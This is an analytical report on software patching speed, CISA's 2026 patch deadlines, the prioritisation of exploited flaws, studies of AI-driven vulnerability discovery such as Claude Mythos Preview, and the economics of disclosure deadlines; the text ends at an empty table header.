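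In October 2025 Microsoft released an emergency patch for Windows Server Update Services, which companies use to distribute Microsoft patches. The CyberWire reports that Palo Alto Networks saw attacks within hours and Trend Micro saw about 100,000 attempts in a week. That left companies very little time to install the patch. The timing doesn't prove that attackers learned of the flaw from the patch, since some may have known already.

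### Medians, means and the machines left over

In 2025, organisations fully patched 26% of the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon. The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains the catalogue, which lists flaws used in real attacks. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11. Verizon's figures come from more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

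Patching can look faster or slower depending on the statistic. Suppose a company has the same flaw on ten machines. It patches nine of them, after 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 20, 40 and 86 days, and never patches the tenth. For the nine patched machines, the median (the middle value) is nine days and the mean (the total divided by nine) is 20. Both leave out the tenth machine. A survival curve includes it by showing the share of all ten machines still unpatched at each point in time. In this example, that share is 30% after 28 days and 10% after a year.

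If the company had also given up on patching the machine that took 86 days, the median would drop to 7.5 days and the mean to about 12. Its record would look better even though it had left two machines unpatched instead of one. People also confuse medians with means. For example, the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* quotes Verizon's 43-day median as a mean.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives all three measures for the same flaws. Qualys sells patching software, so it gains from making the problem look large, but its data are scanning records from more than 10,000 organisations, not survey answers, and Verizon used them in its own report. Each record covers one flaw on one machine. Among the records closed in the year to October 2025, the median time from detection to closure was nine days and the mean was 23.6. The survival curve counts the open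 ones as well:

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Still open, year to October 2024 | Still open, year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The mean fell from 32.0 days a year earlier, and Qualys concludes that organisations were patching faster than ever, although more flaws stayed open at every point on the curve. As in the ten-machine example, some of the drop may come from leaving out slow cases that are still open, because they have no closing time to average. Organisations closed 480 million records, up from 285 million the year before, but the total number of records grew faster, from 296 million to 527 million.

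Most of the flaws still open after a year will probably stay open. Between day 280 and day 364, the open share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, which left about 47 million records still open. Qualys warns that the true share may be slightly higher, because it had less time to observe flaws that CISA listed late in the year. The count starts when CISA lists a flaw, which may be well after the patch came out.

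Verizon's figure of 43 days is probably longer than Qualys's nine because patching a whole organisation takes longer than patching a single machine. This can also explain why organisations closed 91% of records but fully patched only 26% of flaws. If each copy of a flaw independently has a 91% chance of being closed, an organisation with 15 copies has only a 24% chance of closing them all.

Both datasets end in autumn 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview, so they can't show how organisations coped with the much larger number of patches in 2026. Runtime (2026) reports that Microsoft has shipped more patches so far in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

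### Too many flaws or the wrong priorities?

At best, organisations fix 30% to 40% of the catalogue's flaws in the first week after detecting them. In a passage quoted by runZero, Verizon suggests this may be a "speed of light" for patching. In Qualys's records, the share still open a week after detection stayed between 58% and 63% for four years. Abbasi (2026) argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that more staff and better tools can't close the gap, and that companies need automated patching, which Qualys sells.

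Dataminr, another security company, blames poor prioritisation more than a lack of capacity. Poor prioritisation can't be the whole explanation, because the figures cover only flaws in CISA's catalogue, which many organisations already patch first. The comparison with the speed of light also goes too far. The rate may have held steady for four years because of how organisations approve and test changes, and they can alter those processes. Ordinary office computers, many of which install patches automatically, already do much better than servers.

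### Who falls behind

Qualys followed 52 well-known exploited flaws, which may overrepresent the worst cases. The median time to fix flaws in office computers and their programs was consistently under 14 days, but it was 232 days for one flaw in Cisco's network equipment and 125 for one in Oracle's WebLogic server software. These fixes take longer because companies are reluctant to restart machines that other systems depend on, and often have to update them by hand. Forgotten machines lengthen the delay further. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a framework for building Java applications, the median was 49 days but the mean was 266.

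Some users can't install a fix because nobody has made one for their version. When maintainers fix the current release, somebody has to backport the patch (adapt it to older releases still in use). Meanwhile, attackers can study the public patch and try the same flaw on those older releases. Users of embedded software, the code inside devices such as routers and medical scanners, often can't do anything until the device's maker tests the fix and builds an update.

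Hospitals use many such devices and can't easily switch them off. Small firms may have nobody whose job is to install patches. Both are probably slow to patch, but Verizon's breach figures don't show whether they are. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20% of health care breaches and 26% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 31% overall. A low share could mean fewer exploitable machines or more breaches of other kinds, such as those caused by staff mistakes, a chronic problem in health care.

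Murphy and Stone call organisations that neglect security "trailing-edge", whatever their size or industry. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The figure is only a rough guide to practice, because firms may not follow their policies and some firms without one may let their machines update automatically.

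Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect has been fairly safe until now because vulnerable companies far outnumber the people able to attack them. Skilled attackers are scarce because legal software jobs pay well and the police sometimes catch those who choose crime. AI makes attacks cheaper. It also lets attackers exploit new flaws sooner, so a slow company would still be too slow even if it caught up with today's best defenders. Murphy and Stone expect most of these firms to spend more only after serious damage, partly because a company rarely pays for the harm a breach does to its customers.

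Slow-moving firms benefit when they rent software from a large provider that patches it for them. Murphy and Stone accept this, but point out that many of these firms also run old or home-made programs that no provider maintains.

### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on 10 June, sets new patching rules for US civilian agencies in the executive branch, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. It does not cover national security systems. Each deadline depends on four factors: whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. CISA publishes the last three for every CVE, so agencies have to work out only the first.

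CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations:

| Reachable by outsiders | Attack can be automated | Attacker's control | Deadline if in the catalogue | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
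| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The check for intruders is needed because a patch keeps new attackers out but doesn't remove one who is already inside. The table also sets a longer deadline for any flaw that isn't in the catalogue if the agency takes the affected machine off the public internet. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that deadlines can shift in this way as the facts change, and that the rules bind contractors only if their contracts require it.

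Three days is much faster than most organisations manage. In Qualys's data, which cover organisations of all kinds, about two-thirds of records were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw. Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive was issued, to start meeting its deadlines, VulnCheck reports. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires its providers to adopt matching rules by the same day. It is therefore too early to know whether the directive works. Under its 2021 predecessor, agencies had to report progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

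Agencies' own reports can also be wrong. During an earlier emergency over flaws in Cisco firewalls, CISA found that agencies had marked some devices as "patched" after updating them to a version that was still vulnerable, according to SANS, a security training institute.

### Does hurried patching break things?

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Few organisations could afford that, and even a large workforce has to decide how long to test each patch before installing it everywhere. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, a security chief at a New York law firm told Fortune (2024) that there were too many updates to keep up with and that some were too urgent to wait. The crash shows that one bad update can do enormous damage,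 though that update was meant to help detect attacks, not to fix a vulnerability.

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple within about a week. Hendrix and Faler, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, write that this suggests the rush to patch is breaking things. This is plausible because all five run a lot of software, and Microsoft and Apple also had many patches to write. But Hendrix and Faler don't name a patch that caused any of the outages. Large organisations also have outages in ordinary weeks, and it is hard to tell whether five is unusual without knowing how many are normal. Reporters who expect patches to cause trouble may also group unrelated failures together.

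The evidence that hurried patching was to blame would be much stronger if the organisations published reports that traced the outages to particular updates, or if service had returned when they removed an update. It would also help to compare organisations that patched quickly with similar ones that waited, since the faster group should have had more outages if hurried patching caused them.

Testing a patch also carries a risk, because the flaw stays open in the meantime. At the hypothetical risk of 1% a day used above, a week of testing adds about seven percentage points to the chance of a break-in. If no attacker is using the flaw, the week adds almost nothing. A team that could tell which flaws attackers will use could rush those patches and test the others properly.

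### Choosing which flaws to patch

Attackers are known to use only a small fraction of flaws. According to Qualys, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws held 1,517 of the 315,354 CVEs published by February 2026, or 0.48%. Using a different test, Qualys found that 357 of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025 (0.74%) were remotely exploitable, had been used in real attacks and had working demonstration code. Both figures are minimums because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

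Organisations therefore rank flaws. Some start with a list such as CISA's catalogue, which is reliable but includes a flaw only after attackers have used it. Others add a prediction, such as the score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by FIRST, an international association of security teams. EPSS uses features of each CVE and records of past attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will try to exploit it in the next 30 days.

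Two numbers describe how well such a ranking works:

coverage = exploited flaws that the team patched / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that the team patched / all flaws that the team patched

Coverage in this sense is a percentage. Suppose a company has 10,000 open flaws, and attackers will use 100 of them over the next year. They have already used 40 of those 100 against other companies.

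| What the company patches | Flaws patched | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flaws at random | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Only flaws already exploited elsewhere | 40 | 40 | 40% | 100% |
| The 1,000 with the highest predicted risk | 1,000 | 80 | 80% | 8% |
| The 3,000 with the highest predicted risk | 3,000 | 95 | 95% | 3% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 1% |

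With the same 1,000 patches, the company removes eight times as many dangerous flaws by following the ranking as it would by choosing at random. Its efficiency is only 8%, because 920 of the patches prevented no attack, but nobody could have known beforehand which ones those would be. Patching only the flaws already exploited elsewhere would waste no effort but would miss 60 of the 100 dangerous flaws.

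With a ranking, the company no longer has to patch all 10,000 flaws, but to be safe it still has to select all 100 that attackers exploit and patch every copy of each. If each exploited flaw left open has a 5% chance of being used against the company, the 20 that remain at 80% coverage give attackers a 64% chance of at least one success. At 95% coverage, five remain and the chance is 23%.

Ranking flaws by severity alone can miss one that attackers are already using. Attackers were known to be using only one of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in its August 2026 release, CVE-2026-68820, which scored 7.0 out of 10 for severity (SANS, 2026). A team that patched only flaws scoring 9 or above would have left it open. CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities with a three-day deadline.

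Attackers can also respond to the ranking. If defenders reliably patch the top 1,000 flaws, lower-ranked ones become more attractive. EPSS and similar systems base their predictions on past attacks, most of which date from when writing an exploit took skilled human work. If AI makes exploits easy to write, attackers may start using flaws that previously weren't worth the effort, and the scores for those flaws will be too low until the new attacks show up in the data.

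Lists of exploited flaws have a different weakness, because a flaw is added only after somebody has been attacked. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* reports a warning from Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, that defenders have less and less time to wait for confirmed exploitation of widely used products connected to the internet. CISA's directive partly allows for this by setting a three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws on exposed machines, even flaws that aren't in the catalogue. In the year to October 2025, some organisations closed 63.7 million of Qualys's records before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of records grew faster, so the share closed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

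Provos, a security engineer whose own 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD was among those Mythos found, thinks defenders can't win by patching faster. *The Day After the Zero-Days* (Provos, 2026) recommends controls that limit what an attacker can do with any flaw, known or unknown. One is to block servers from making outgoing connections unless someone has approved them, which stops many intruders from fetching the tools they need for the next step. Others are physical security keys for logging in and a rule that only approved programs may run. In his analysis of public breach reports, these three controls would have impeded about 65% of the incidents. They wouldn't necessarily have stopped those attacks, and they work fully only if an organisation applies them on every machine. But the organisation doesn't have to predict which flaw attackers will use next.

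## Have attackers gained since AI began finding flaws at scale?

Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but the number of flaws made public grew faster. Most of the growth in attacks seems to have come from flaws that were already public. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether early access to a strong model protects the companies that get it.

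### Companies with and without Mythos

Mosk compares 13 companies and organisations that had access to Claude Mythos Preview (the 12 launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Anthropic, plus IBM) with 267 Chinese technology companies. The Chinese companies make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems, but couldn't join Glasswing because Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from its models since September 2025. They could use Chinese AI models, which were weaker at finding flaws.

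Disclosures by the Glasswing companies might have risen even without Mythos, so Mosk measures how much faster they grew than those of the Chinese companies. Suppose a Glasswing company goes from disclosing 20 flaws a month to 48, a 2.4-fold increase, while a Chinese company goes from 10 to 11, a 1.1-fold increase. Dividing 2.4 by 1.1 gives an estimate that access to Mythos multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. This estimate is right only if both companies' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Mythos.

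Mosk's actual estimate, for the six months on either side of the launch, is also about 2.2. For an average Glasswing company, which had published 29 flaws a month, that means about 36 more a month. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws weren't all trivial. Most also seem to have been new finds, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Clearing out old reports would have raised it.

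Mosk repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version of the analysis | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main comparison with 267 Chinese companies | 120% |
| Nine Russian companies added | 120% |
| Only 27 named Chinese companies | 90% |
| Glasswing companies allowed their own long-term trend | 99% |
| Pretend launch in April 2025 | None |
| Separate effect allowed for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026 | 63% |
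| 26 large companies outside China, up to May 2026 | 40% |

The result also holds when Mosk leaves out any one Glasswing company. The uncertainty is hard to calculate with so few of these companies, but 11 of Mosk's 12 methods give a range that excludes zero.

The last two rows suggest that the main figure may overstate what Mythos added. Anyone outside the barred countries could use Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, so part of the gap may reflect access to Anthropic's public models. That test probably subtracts too much, because it also counts the March rise as Opus's effect, when launch partners were already using Mythos that month.

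Mosk's comparison with other large companies covers only the first two months after the launch, because some of them may have got Mythos when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, published 28 flaws a month before the launch, 67 a month in April and May, and 719 a month from June to September, an increase no Glasswing company exceeded.

Flaws credited to internal teams at the average Glasswing company rose from about four a month to 32, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that access to Mythos helped. But flaws credited to outsiders, who had no access, also rose, from 18 to 54. Public AI models and a general rush to find bugs probably explain some of that increase.

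Chinese disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Since 2021 vendors have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not share details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. If China had tightened these rules in April 2026, the Glasswing companies would look better by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese vendors published 62 flaws a month under their own CVE numbers after the launch, up from 46. But public data can't reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

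### Where the outside researchers went

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected from the comparison group, and about two and a half times as many as expected in the code of other companies outside China. They were as likely as before to be active in any given month. If this pattern is real, companies without Mythos gained some of the human attention that the Glasswing companies no longer needed.

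The change is small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw every two years for a researcher who specialised in Glasswing code. Part of the decline may have started before the launch. Outside reports to the Glasswing companies also tripled overall, mostly from people with no credits in 2024, so the specialists may have been avoiding competition from new bug hunters as much as from the companies' own AI.

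### Large vendors keep pace while volunteers fall behind

Mosk checked whether the doubling in flaws had slowed repairs, using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' finds to vendors. Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing companies fixed the reported flaws as fast as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still passed on fixes for the Glasswing companies' flaws in a median of one day.

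Even before the launch, the vendors fixed only 28% of the programme's reports within 90 days. Both measures also leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 companies, while Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first month. These companies could have a long backlog of unfixed flaws that outsiders can't see.

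Volunteer projects have done worse, with patches for only about one in eight of Anthropic's reports by November. One reason is that they have less spare capacity. Suppose a vendor's team can fix 10 flaws a week and receives four, while a volunteer can fix one a week and receives 0.8. If reports double for both, the formula for a simple queue shows the vendor's mean time to a fix rising from a sixth of a week to half a week. The volunteer's mean time was already five weeks, and after the doubling the backlog grows without limit.

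A large vendor can also move staff onto repairs. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its own, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Vendors usually wait for a fix before announcing flaws they found themselves, so the flaws they disclose are mostly fixed already, while those reported to volunteers still need repair.

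Mosk's figures for individual companies may show the same divide. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, published about nine flaws a month before the launch, 13 in April and May, and fewer than 10 from June to September. By then Microsoft was publishing almost six times as many as before. However, the foundation's total is too low to include most Linux kernel flaws, and a flat count could equally mean that people found few flaws or that they fixed few.

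### A smaller share of a larger number

The share of the Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, relative to the Chinese companies. Relative to the 26 other large companies, the one-month fall was not statistically significant, but the three-month share fell by about two thirds, from 1.9%. The number of flaws exploited within three months did not change after the launch, staying at about 6.5 of those that the Glasswing companies published each month.

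The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. By Mosk's counts, the Glasswing companies published about 343 flaws a month before the launch and 675 a month in April and May. If attackers exploited 6.5 a month in both periods, the share would drop from 1.9% to 1.0%. A company could also lower its share by publishing hundreds of flaws that no attacker would have used. Mosk attributes the fall to this kind of dilution and calls it "suggestive rather than established".

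The share of flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese companies, but the same caution applies. Companies often learn of a zero-day by catching an attack, while flaws found by scanning code have usually not been seen in attacks, so adding them lowers the share almost automatically. If Mythos were depriving attackers of flaws, the number of zero-days should fall, and so far it has not. It may be too early to tell, because attackers probably prepared most mid-2026 zero-days before the launch, and the Glasswing companies have only about four zero-days a month.

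Still, attacks didn't rise along with disclosures, which is somewhat reassuring. The extra flaws were as dangerous as earlier ones according to EPSS, the system that predicts exploitation, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Mosk suggests attacks didn't rise because attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable targets. Some of the exploit code may also be useless, since VulnCheck (2026) linked much of the 2025 growth in such code to AI-generated examples, some of which didn't work.

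Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing companies but not a moderate change. That is true of all exploitation within three months, where the 95% range runs from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. But the published estimate for attacks that began only after disclosure, which extra disclosures would be most likely to cause, ranges from a 78% fall to almost a tripling.

These counts also cover only flaws published up to May 2026, before the largest surge in disclosures. Mosk can see when a vendor released a fix but not when users installed it, so the study can't show whether the software people run became safer.

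### Attacks soon after disclosure

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers flaws from all vendors. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI tools, or 1.3%. Garrity compared this with 1.4% for all flaws and concluded that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to attract attackers. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%.

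The comparison with 1.4% is rough because that figure divides all flaws newly known to be exploited, including some more than four years old, by the number of flaws published in the same six months. Attackers exploited only about 200 of the newly published flaws within 31 days, or roughly 0.6%, so AI-found flaws may be riskier than other recent flaws. But the rate for AI-found flaws rests on only 14 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

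Garrity also reported that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. That sounds as if attackers got faster, but the full version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), has a breakdown that makes the picture less simple:

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws listed in 2025 | Flaws listed in the first half of 2026 |
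|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year after | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years after | 26% | 19% |

In both periods, about 38% of the flaws had evidence of exploitation within a month of publication. The median fell partly because old flaws made up less of the list. Among the flaws exploited within a month, however, attacks shifted from before publication to just after it. In 2025, VulnCheck listed about seven flaws a month with evidence of exploitation 1 to 31 days after publication. In 2026, it listed 12 or 13 a month.

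Google's Threat Intelligence Group found a similar shift in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The group counted 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, so exploitation of already public flaws rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to analyse patches and demonstration code, but it hasn't established that they are.

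Compared with the previous six months, Google's count rose by 71% and VulnCheck's by only 10%. VulnCheck's list is several times longer, so the two may be counting different kinds of attack. VulnCheck's half-year also ended soon after the main AI bug-hunting programmes began, with Glasswing starting in April and Microsoft's and OpenAI's in May. Google's period includes July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, which could be the start of a trend or one bad month.

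AI may also be changing which flaws become public. Half of the flaws that Google judged likely to be AI-found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers directing their AI agents at critical software. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but were still only 3% of the total.

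### What a time to exploit of minus seven days means

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw has fallen to minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Mandiant counts from the patch's release, so the time is negative for any flaw that attackers used before then. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The new figure comes from investigations in 2025, before Mythos, so it doesn't reflect any effect Mythos had. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI.

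A negative mean time from patch to exploitation shows that attackers exploited at least some flaws before a patch existed, but not that they usually do. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, yet anyone who patches within nine days is safe from attacks on nine of the ten. If attackers instead exploit all ten flaws seven days before the patch, the mean is the same, but nobody can patch in time for the first attacks.

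In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Czarniak (2026) takes Mandiant's figure to mean that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists. That may be true, but a mean alone doesn't show how often this happens. In Mosk's data, 57% of the exploited flaws in the Glasswing companies' products were already under attack when published, compared with 25% for the Chinese companies, so the answer depends heavily on whose products are sampled.

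The mean can also change in misleading ways. It falls if investigators discover that an old break-in started a year earlier than they thought, although attackers haven't become any faster. If attackers exploit ten more flaws three days after their patches come out, the mean in either example rises from minus seven days to minus two, which looks like an improvement even though twice as many flaws have been exploited.

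Mandiant's mean would be more useful with a median. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives both the median and mean time until a flaw enters CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. All such figures leave out the many flaws that attackers aren't known to have used.

### Attacks that used AI-found flaws

The clearest documented case is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent from Hacktron AI found without human direction. Mascellino reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and that five more had joined within a week. Google describes cases like this as an early indicator, not an established trend. VulnCheck has also seen attackers use CVE-2026-26980, one of the flaws credited to Anthropic, against machines that VulnCheck had deliberately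 left vulnerable.

In these cases attackers used flaws that defenders' AI had already found, but attackers have also started to search with AI themselves. Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's discovery may have prevented this. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that a criminal group used language models to find a logic flaw in a popular open-source administration tool, and that the flaw let the group bypass two-factor authentication. Google's report also covers state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia that use AI for vulnerability research, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

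VulnCheck's rate of 1.3% would not reveal attacks of this second kind, because it covers only flaws publicly credited to AI, and criminals don't announce how they found theirs. If such a flaw comes to light, it will usually be recorded as an ordinary zero-day. The low rate is therefore compatible with attackers gaining almost nothing from AI discovery or gaining a lot from private searches.

### What detection misses

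Every figure for exploitation depends on somebody noticing an attack and reporting it. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days in 2025, but warns that this includes only detected and disclosed cases and may change as past incidents are discovered. Kutscher describes attackers who stayed inside network devices for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for only 90. If the logs from the break-in are gone when a company discovers the intruder, it may be unable to learn which flaw let them in.

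Detection is also uneven. For exploited flaws in Chinese companies' products, the first evidence of exploitation appeared a median of 175 days after the flaw was published. For those in Glasswing companies' products, the median was the day of publication, partly because some of these companies have their own teams watching for attacks. Official lists also miss many exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against its deliberately vulnerable machines, and CISA's catalogue included only 12 of them.

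The main limitation of these studies is that they count exploited flaws rather than victims. If AI let attackers use the same ten flaws against ten times as many organisations, attackers would gain a great deal, but these counts would stay the same.

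## When should a flaw be made public, and who pays for the fix?

A finder who has told a maintainer about a flaw must decide how long to keep it from everyone else. Publishing it before a patch exists helps attackers exploit it, but promising never to publish removes one of the maintainer's reasons to patch it quickly. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built a model to determine how long this delay should be.

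### The best deadline

In the model, a planner acting for the public sets the date on which it will publish the flaw, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more, but waiting exposes users to greater losses because attackers may find the flaw themselves. The vendor bears only part of those losses, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone, and the planner sets an earlier publication date to pressure it to patch sooner.

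A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a patch that takes t days costs the vendor K / t dollars, with K = 2,025,000. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $9,000 a day if it is public without a patch, and a quarter of these losses fall on the vendor. The patch ends the losses, so:

total cost = K / t + 1,000 × (days secret) + 9,000 × (days public without a patch)

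| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of the work | Users' and vendor's losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | $22,500 | $90,000 | $112,500 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $33,750 | $60,000 | $93,750 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | $67,500 | $30,000 | $97,500 |
| 7 days | Day 30 | $67,500 | $214,000 | $281,500 |
| Immediate publication | Day 30 | $67,500 | $270,000 | $337,500 |

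Without a deadline, the vendor takes 90 days, because by then another day of delay saves it $250 in work and costs it $250 in losses. A 45-day deadline is best for everyone combined. The vendor doesn't find it worthwhile to fix the flaw in less than 30 days, even when the flaw is public, so a deadline shorter than that only leaves users exposed for longer.

In this version the patch always arrives on the day of the best deadline, while in the full model it only sometimes does. Arora and colleagues also find that a longer window doesn't always lead to a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature, the best window is shorter, but users who can't may end up worse off.

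### Do deadlines speed up patches?

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested the central assumption in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from the coordination centre CERT and the website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. That fits the model, but attackers may already have been using some of the flaws that became public, which would have hurried the vendors anyway.

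Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has for years given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. It reported in 2022 that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it sent them under that deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average fix time had dropped from about 80 days to 52 in three years. Nobody knows how fast the same vendors would have been without a deadline. Most of them were also large companies with paid security staff.

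Anthropic's open-source reports aren't a good test of whether deadlines speed up fixes, because Anthropic has often not published flaws when its 90-day limit passed. In June, Garrity counted ten findings past the limit that Anthropic had not disclosed, and another 168 were due to reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic allowed an extra 30 days for overdue serious flaws. This may well have protected users, but maintainers who expect an extension have less reason to rush.

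### What AI changes

AI affects at least two of the numbers in the example. If attackers can find the same flaws more easily, users lose more for each day of secrecy, which is a reason for a shorter window. But cutting a day from the window takes more work if repair teams are overloaded, and that is a reason for a longer one. The next table multiplies or divides these numbers by four and keeps everything else the same.

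| Change | Daily loss while secret | K | Best deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 2,025,000 | 45 days |
| Rediscovery more likely | $4,000 | 2,025,000 | 30 days |
| Repair capacity scarcer | $1,000 | 8,100,000 | 90 days |
| Both | $4,000 | 8,100,000 | 60 days |
| Rediscovery more likely, repair easier | $4,000 | 506,250 | 15 days |

With both changes, a 30-day deadline would be worse than a 90-day one. The vendor would still need 60 days, so users would be exposed to a public flaw for a month, and the total cost would be $525,000 instead of $450,000. But if AI makes flaws easier to fix as well as to find, the best deadline drops to about two weeks. The case for much shorter deadlines depends on how much AI can speed up repair, including the maintainer's review.

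*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* supports the argument from rediscovery. It models a hacker, software vendors and users who decide whether to install updates. In this model, disclosing a flaw by releasing an update can be the best policy only if the hacker needs few resources to search for a zero-day. An update reveals a lot to a hacker who lacks the resources to search, but one who can search easily might have found the flaw anyway. AI makes searching easy for more attackers, though the evidence on rediscovery is still too weak to say how many.

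Deadlines also work only if the person under pressure can respond. A volunteer loses no sales when users suffer and may have no colleague to take over other work. Suppose a volunteer needs 120 days to write a patch, whatever the deadline. With the original losses, publication after 30 days costs users $840,000, seven times what they would lose if the flaw stayed secret until the patch. In practice, publication is somewhat less harmful because users can take precautions and other programmers can offer help, but it doesn't give the volunteer more time to work on the patch.

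### From 90 days to 30

On 16 November, Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, says the reason is that others are more likely to find the same flaws. Project Zero is also shortening its deadline, but more slowly, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

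| Finder and type of flaw | Reports made in 2026 | During 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
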